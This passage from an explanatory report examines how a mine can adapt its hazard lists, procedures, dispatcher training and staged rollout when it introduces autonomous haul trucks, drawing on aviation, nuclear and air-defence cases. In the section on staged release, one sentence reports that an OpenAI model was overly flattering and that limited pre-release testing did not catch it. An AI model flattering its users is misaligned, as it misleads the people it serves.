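| Nothing | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 7.7% |
| Adds a badge to autonomous trucks | 0.0001 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 7.7% |
| Shows how each truck is failing | 0.0003 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 5.2% |
| Corrects her mental model | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

The badge removes two-thirds of the failures to notice, but the total barely changes because the dispatcher was already noticing nearly every slow truck. The last row uses the method's lowest starting value for understanding and deciding, 0.001, so it represents the best that a corrected mental model could achieve. The NRC designed the method for nuclear plants, so the figures are not predictions for a mine. The calculation also treats the badge and the mental model as separate, although a good badge might prompt the dispatcher to revise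 her beliefs.

The weights vary in quality. Most come from a database of experiments, operating records and expert estimates. Xing and colleagues found that interface problems raised the error rate for noticing information by a factor of 1.2 to 6. A weight of 3 is well within that range, but they had not separated out the effects of other working conditions. They found no usable error rates for how interface problems affect understanding or deciding, and assigned many of the relevant studies to other factors, such as task complexity.

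The evidence on similar controls, the entry closest to the steelworks accident, is particularly thin. The weight of 1.2 is a placeholder the NRC uses when studies show harm but their results can't be converted into error rates. One source is a set of German maintenance records with seven cases in which someone chose the wrong control. Xing and colleagues give the number of opportunities for this error as 3,588 in their text but 8,058 in the accompanying table, and the table's figure makes the error rate less than half as high.

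Xiao and colleagues reproduce the interface weights in their paper but object that the criteria for choosing between them are vague and qualitative, so two analysts could disagree about whether the same screen signals a technical difference. Xiao and colleagues instead propose measuring how many items are on the screen, how far the operator has to move the cursor, and how many names are close in meaning, such as "Main Pump Start" and "Auxiliary Pump Start". A program trained on these measurements matched the experts' category 87.5% of the time on average.

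The measurements could help a designer check whether two command names are too alike. But the experts placed all 39 routes through the simulator's screens in three categories, and "no sign of technical difference" was not one of them, so the study did not test the weight of 3.

The largest relevant weight in the NRC document is 17, for both understanding and deciding, and it applies when staff have a procedure that does not match the situation. An analyst would therefore treat a manual written for human-driven trucks as a much more serious weakness than a missing badge on the dispatcher's screen.

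## Training and procedures at rollout

The mine has to rewrite its procedures as well as its display, and then teach people to use both. A sensible order for the work is:

1. Rebuild the hazard list, starting from the ways the new trucks can fail.
2. Mark every existing safeguard "keep" or "retire", and "add" safeguards for hazards that have none.
3. Test what the dispatchers expect the trucks to do.
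4. Train them on the differences.
5. Introduce the trucks in stages.
6. Monitor the results, and revise the list, the procedures and the training.

The order matters because an instructor can't design practice for a failure that nobody has listed, or correct a wrong expectation that nobody has found. No known study has tested the whole sequence, but there is some evidence on most steps.

### The hazard list and the safeguards

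A reviewer who starts from the old manual can identify precautions the mine no longer needs, but not the new ones it lacks. She should start with what the new trucks do (travel, load, stop, wait for recovery) and ask how each task can go wrong and who would notice. NSW Resources, a state government agency, tells mines in its guideline on autonomous mobile plant to identify and control the new risks that come with a change in process or machinery.

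Some of these risks begin in the control room. PACE Today's coverage of Western Australia's code of practice describes a collision between an autonomous haul truck and a water cart with a driver, which significantly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries. The mine had inadequate processes for managing changes when it planned and assigned roads in the control system. The cart's driver had a device for following the trucks' paths but still did not know what the truck was about to do.

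For the haul trucks, part of the marked list might look like this:

| Safeguard | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre inspections | Keep | A tyre can burst with or without a driver |
| Fatigue checks on truck drivers | Retire when nobody drives the trucks | The hazard has left the cab |
| Fatigue checks in the control room | Add | A tired dispatcher can miss alarms from the whole fleet |
| Procedure for a lost data link | Add | The truck may stop on a blind bend |
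| Second check of every change to the road map | Add | An error can send a truck into another vehicle's path |

Fatigue checks appear twice because an old rule marked "keep" would still refer to drivers, and nobody would apply it to the dispatcher.

### A Swedish method for finding wrong expectations

The mine can't simply ask the dispatcher which of her beliefs are wrong, because she would have corrected them if she knew. In *Safety Assessment 2030*, Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues (2024), from Sweden's air navigation service, LFV, and the company Saab, set out a more structured way to find these beliefs. They had reviewed 17 safety assessment methods and found that 15 gave no explicit help with automation surprise.

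Their method distinguishes an operator's surprise from the *discrepancy of expectation* that precedes it, in which her belief about the automation differs significantly from what it actually does. She is surprised only if she notices the discrepancy. On this view, surprise is protective because it gives her a chance to correct her mistake. Because discrepancies can go unnoticed, a month without surprises is weak evidence that her expectations are correct.

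The assessors look for discrepancies by examining *critical cues*, the pieces of information an operator uses to make safety-critical decisions. They work with experienced operators through four steps:

1. Identify each automated function, usually from its indicator on the interface.
2. List the critical cues that the function provides, including those an operator would need in an abnormal situation.
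3. Give each cue a *corruption mode*, a short description of how it could mislead the operator or escape her notice, such as "too late", "too small" or "too similar".
4. Describe the resulting hazard: why the cue matters in that situation, and how the operator's expectation would differ from what the automation does.

They then assess the consequences of each hazard in the usual way.

In the mine, one function is displaying truck positions, and the critical cue is the truck's symbol. Suppose a truck loses its data link, but the screen keeps moving its symbol to where the truck should be. The symbol is then "too similar" to one that shows a live position. The hazard is that the dispatcher sends a grader down a road she wrongly believes is clear.

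In March 2014, after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared from air traffic controllers' radar, the airline's operations centre believed that its flight-following system was still exchanging signals with the aircraft. Controllers accepted the positions the centre supplied, which were only projections of the planned flight. The airline corrected the mistake more than two hours after the aircraft's transponder had gone silent.

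A missing or inconspicuous cue can be just as harmful. When Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, the crew had switched off automatic speed control without realising it. Meyer and colleagues suggest "too small" or "too hidden" as possible corruption modes for the indication that should have alerted the crew.

The method covers only situations in which the automation works as specified but the operator expects something else. The mine would still need a conventional analysis of technical failures, such as blocked sensors and broken radios.

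### What the three workshops showed

Meyer and colleagues tried the method on three air traffic systems:

| System | What it does | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant for en-route traffic | Recommends how to keep aircraft apart | Two controllers | Worked well, though finding the relevant cues was a challenge |
| Remote tower for several airports | Displays video, radar and weather so that one controller can serve two airports | Two controllers | Difficult; they struggled to identify the automation and put their expectations into words |
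| Digital tower assistant | Plans and issues clearances for arriving aircraft in simple traffic | Two people who had used it as controllers, two designers and a human factors expert | Found many hazards in a day |

The least automated system was the hardest to assess. Meyer and colleagues think this was because the controllers had used most of its components for years and no longer noticed their own expectations of them. They also consider whether expectations about a simple display are harder to identify than expectations about a machine that acts. The workshop on the digital assistant also had the advantage of starting with a live demonstration and including two of the people who understood the assistant's design.

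If familiarity was the problem, it would also affect an interface shared by the old and new systems. A dispatcher who has watched the same truck symbols for years may find it hard to list what she expects of them, much as Woltz's students could not recognise the sequences they had practised. The Swedish guideline recommends giving operators a demonstration, or a recording they can talk through afterwards. The mine could also freeze a simulated screen as a truck slows, and ask the dispatcher what has happened and what the truck will do next. If she answers "the driver has seen a rock", the assessors know that her mental model doesn't match the new system, without having asked her to describe it.

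The workshops showed that experienced safety assessors could use the method to produce lists of plausible hazards. They did not show whether it finds more hazards than ordinary brainstorming, because nobody held a brainstorming session on the same systems. The report also doesn't compare the lists with what happened in operation, so it gives no rate of missed hazards or false alarms. Meyer and colleagues themselves suspect that the guideline requires too much prior knowledge.

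### A method that starts from the machine

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), who work for the company Synoptix, propose a method that designers could use earlier. ("Left shifting" means moving work toward the start of a project.) Analysts draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, mark every point where one passes something to the other, and apply a general list of failures to each point. They then adapt the failures to the system and trace the causes and effects of each one.

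The general list has two parts. The first covers whether people will use the machine's output as its designer intended, or misuse, abuse or ignore it. The second covers the output itself, including how accurate it is, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether a small change in input causes a large change in output. It also covers how well the machine performs near the limits of the conditions its designers planned for.

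The paper's example is an imaginary AI assistant that recommends a landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. If the air traffic controller can't understand the recommendation in time, she might start to ignore the assistant or accept its advice blindly, so one fault can lead to opposite errors. At the mine, an instruction to "pay more attention to the system" would help if people were ignoring it, but might encourage them to accept its advice blindly.

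This method would find a blocked sensor more readily than the Swedish one because it includes machine faults. But it might miss the dispatcher's old belief that a driver has seen a rock, because its diagram shows what passes between her and the new truck and leaves out the driver, who is no longer there. The Swedish method starts with what she believes, so it has a better chance of finding this.

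There is also less evidence for the newer method. Larwood and colleagues applied it to an invented example, concentrated on the middle three of its five steps, and did not test it with users. A mine could reasonably use their questions when choosing trucks and the Swedish questions once it has something to show its dispatchers.

### Ten experts on bad training

Instructors can use the list of wrong expectations to decide what to teach, but poor training can introduce new mistakes. To learn how this happens, Pennings and colleagues interviewed ten training experts, seven from commercial aviation and one each from military aviation, shipping and healthcare. All had more than 15 years' experience as instructors.

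Several experts were concerned about lack of time. One recalled a simulator session in which he chose to divert to a distant airport near the coast. The instructor agreed that this was the right decision but, to save time, asked him to land at a small mountain airstrip that a pilot would never choose in reality. The expert thought the instructor should have praised the decision and then ended the exercise.

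A short course can also overtrain people for one emergency and leave them less prepared for others. Pilots repeatedly practise aborting a take-off within a second of an engine failure. According to one account in the interviews, 90% of pilots also aborted when a tyre burst, which was the wrong response because the damaged aircraft could not brake well enough to stop on the runway. The paper gives no source for the percentage, so it is best read as an instructor's impression, but the account does show how training can create a strong-but-wrong habit.

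The experts also worried about instructors who did not know a simulator's limits. One expert had learned in the simulator to rescue a late landing in a heavy 737-900 by adding power. He later found that if the real aircraft bounced with the power on, it could retract the panels that hold it on the runway and begin to fly again. An instructor who judged only whether the landing was smooth would have approved of the technique.

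Investigators raised a similar concern after American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001. The pilot had made excessive rudder movements after the aircraft hit turbulence from another plane. The investigators thought an unrealistic simulator exercise might have taught him to respond too aggressively, although the design of the rudder system also contributed.

Emergency procedures for two aircraft types may be largely the same but differ in detail. One expert recommended that pilots who change types train those differences thoroughly, and this advice applies directly to similar-looking systems. The underlying problem came up in three of the nine interviews, where experts said that pilots changing aircraft might need extra training to unlearn automatic habits.

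Pennings and colleagues found their ten experts through their own professional network and took notes instead of recording the interviews, although the experts checked the notes. They believe they heard all the main concerns from commercial aviation, but interviews with ten people cannot show how common those concerns are or which remedy works. All ten experts agreed that their field does not usually measure the effects of training. They disagreed on some other points, such as whether pilots who practise stall recovery by deliberately ignoring warnings will learn to ignore them in flight.

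### What training must add to a notice

A notice that autonomous trucks sometimes slow because of a weak positioning signal may not change how the dispatcher responds. She could understand the notice and answer a question about it, but the next time a truck slowed, still wait for it to speed up again. The students in the steelworks experiment knew that two keys had changed places, but they still pressed the old ones.

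The notice tells the operator about the change, but it does not weaken her habit of waiting. She needs to practice a different response until it becomes her first reaction. The exercise has to use the familiar cue, on the screen she will use at work.

Experienced professionals need training too. In *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation*, Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment by Dehais and Peysakhovich in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. The pilots could solve the problem by reducing the selected speed, but many repeatedly disconnected and reconnected the autopilot or turned other knobs, which didn't help. The experiment didn't involve a change of aircraft, but it suggests that surprised professionals can persist with an action that isn't working.

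ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists three ways in which automation may surprise people, and these could form a minimum set of exercises for the dispatcher:

- **Unexpected behaviour.** A truck slows because of a weak signal, not an obstacle.
- **Unexpected handover.** A truck stops and waits for her to decide what it should do.
- **Unexpected change of mode.** She closes one road, and this changes how trucks elsewhere behave.

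The exercises should include trucks that slow for real obstacles, where waiting is still correct. Otherwise a trainee may learn to treat every slow truck as a signal failure, like the pilots who treated a burst tyre as an engine failure. However, Pennings and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Landman and colleagues in which too much variation, as well as too little, could lead to negative transfer.

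The instructor should record the dispatcher's first action, even if she corrects it and the exercise ends well. The number of correct first actions she needs depends on how often the mine can tolerate the response she learned on the old system. If she still gave that response in 20% of cases, she would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting 14 exercises right in a row, so 14 straight successes are fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. She would need 59 in a row to show that it is below 5%. These figures assume that she is no more alert in training than at work.

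That assumption is doubtful if all the exercises take place on one morning. The mine could spread them over several weeks and run them without warning at busy times, because experts in two of the interviews said people may return to old habits under stress. It should also test her again some months later.

### Patriot and Aegis

Training and written policy can lead organisations to use similar automation in very different ways. CSET compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can detect and identify a target and fire at it without a human command, though a person can stop the engagement.

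| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred use | Automatic engagement was the default in the Army's 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a target |
| Training | Rote drills that encouraged trust in the system | Warnings that identification equipment may fail |
| Accident | Shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, with three deaths | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, with nearly 300 deaths |

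*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the Army came to rely on automatic engagement. Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot. The system's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where targets were harder to identify, so much the same automation carried a greater risk of hitting the wrong target.

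Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In effect, it weakened a safeguard because the automation seemed to make that safeguard less necessary.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado. Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a missile was fired, but they kept the system in automatic mode. Radar interference later produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18.

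The standby rule was a reasonable safeguard, but it changed the effect of an order that sounded harmless. A mine that adds a safeguard should therefore include it in the hazard review. If the mine holds all its trucks at a junction as a precaution, somebody needs to know whether "release" will start one truck or all of them.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's identification of targets and added exercises based on the 2003 incidents. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer and that similar incidents still occurred when tests departed from the script. He had warned against relying on the automatic mode since 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but he did make his argument well before the accidents.

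Automation can be right when its operators are wrong, so the Patriot deaths don't show that people should always distrust it. According to CSET, Aegis correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew of the USS *Vincennes* reported a descending military aircraft. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

The manual CSET quotes as evidence on Navy training dates from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down, so it cannot show what the crew that fired had learned. The manual also requires sailors to assume an aircraft is an enemy if it does not give the correct response and time is short, so a crew could follow it and be sceptical of its equipment without being slow to fire.

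The comparison supports the claim that policy and training affect how people use a system. Two mines could buy the same trucks and get different results if one told its dispatchers to intervene only after an alarm and the other expected them to question a truck's behaviour. The comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because the accidents happened 15 years apart in different circumstances and CSET does not say how many times each system could have fired at the wrong target.

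### Parallel running and staged release

Hawley advises first-time users of an automated system to expect a period in which they find its faults and learn what it can do. Trust should grow gradually and apply only to situations in which the system has proved reliable. For example, a month of good performance on dry day shifts would not justify the same trust on a dusty night.

There are two common ways to organise such a period. In *parallel running*, the old and new systems work on the same task so that staff can compare them. In a *staged release*, the new system starts with a few users, places or shifts and then expands. No known study has tested whether either approach leaves operators with fewer outdated habits than a sudden change does, so the case for them rests on experience and reasoning.

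Parallel running suits software updates. The mine's supplier could feed recorded sensor data to both versions of the driving software and look for cases that only the new one gets wrong. But no truck would act on the new version's decisions, so the test could not show how a water cart driver or dispatcher would react to them.

A staged release includes people's reactions to the new system. The six converted trucks at the Western Australian gold mine, for example, began with day shifts. But people running a trial find only the problems they look for. OpenAI tested its overly flattering model on a small number of users before release, and the problem still reached everyone else.

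A small rollout stage also reveals little about rare failures. If a failure occurs on average once in every 1,000 truck-shifts, six trucks that each work one shift a day have about a 16% chance of encountering it in a month, or 180 truck-shifts. They would need about 500 days to have a 95% chance of encountering it. A fleet of 40 trucks on two shifts a day would need only about 37 days, but by then a serious failure could affect the whole mine.

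The mine should therefore use the first stage to limit harm and find common problems, and should create rare problems deliberately. For example, it could cut a truck's data link on an empty road while an experienced dispatcher is on duty, and watch how the truck and the dispatcher respond.

Introducing autonomous trucks in stages can create new hazards. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum warns that combining autonomous and manned operations may create risks beyond those of conventional mining. While the screen shows both manned and autonomous trucks, the dispatcher has to remember that the same symbol can stand for trucks that behave differently. Starting the autonomous trucks in a separate area avoids some of this confusion, but the mine still needs a later stage to find out how they behave around other vehicles.

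### When to retire a safeguard

If the mine removes a safeguard too early, it may expose people to a hazard that only seemed to be gone. For example, the trucks no longer have regular drivers, but maintenance workers may still drive them to the workshop at the end of a long shift. If the mine keeps a safeguard too long, it wastes effort that could have gone to the new hazards, and staff may learn that some rules in the manual are pointless.

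A simple calculation helps to compare these costs. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard still exists, *L* the monthly loss that the safeguard would prevent if it does, and *B* the monthly loss that the same effort would prevent elsewhere. The mine should retire the safeguard if

*pL* < *B*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hazard remains, *L* is 200 and *B* is 6 (all invented figures). Retiring the safeguard would then bring an expected loss of 10 a month and a gain of only 6, so the mine should keep it. If an inspection lowers the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to 4 and the mine should retire it.

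Retirement brings no benefit unless the mine moves the effort, because *B* is otherwise zero. The calculation also treats the decision as final, although the mine can often learn more by waiting.

The reviewer should look for the cause of the hazard rather than wait for accidents, because a clean record may only mean that the safeguard is working, as it did on the Therac-20. For driver fatigue, this means checking the records for everyone who has driven a truck since the change.

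Where it is still unclear whether a safeguard is needed, the mine can suspend it in one area, with a review date and a condition for restoring it. For example, the mine could suspend fatigue checks on a haul road that has only autonomous trucks but continue them in the workshop. Safeguards against rare but catastrophic accidents should stay longer, because a few months without an accident would be weak evidence that they are no longer needed.

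### Monitoring after the change

Reports of surprises are useful once the trucks are at work. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 48 Swedish air traffic controllers and found that they experienced surprises even with systems that mainly displayed information. None of the surprises had led to aircraft coming too close together. The controllers blamed a system malfunction in 42% of cases, poor knowledge of the system in 23%, and unclear displays in 23%. In a separate review of incident reports, the researchers found that reports of confusing displays had led to improvements.

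But the dispatcher can report only the surprises she notices. The mine could repeat the frozen-screen test every few months and compare her predictions with what the trucks do. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the recommendations they accept. A dispatcher who accepts every suggested route may be relying on the system too much, or the routes may be good, so a supervisor would need to review some of the decisions before drawing a conclusion.

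The mine should also record what people do when the procedures don't fit. If three dispatchers have each invented a way to restart a truck that has lost its link, the manual is probably missing a step. If a software update changes why trucks slow down, the mine should review its hazard list before it sends the dispatchers another notice.
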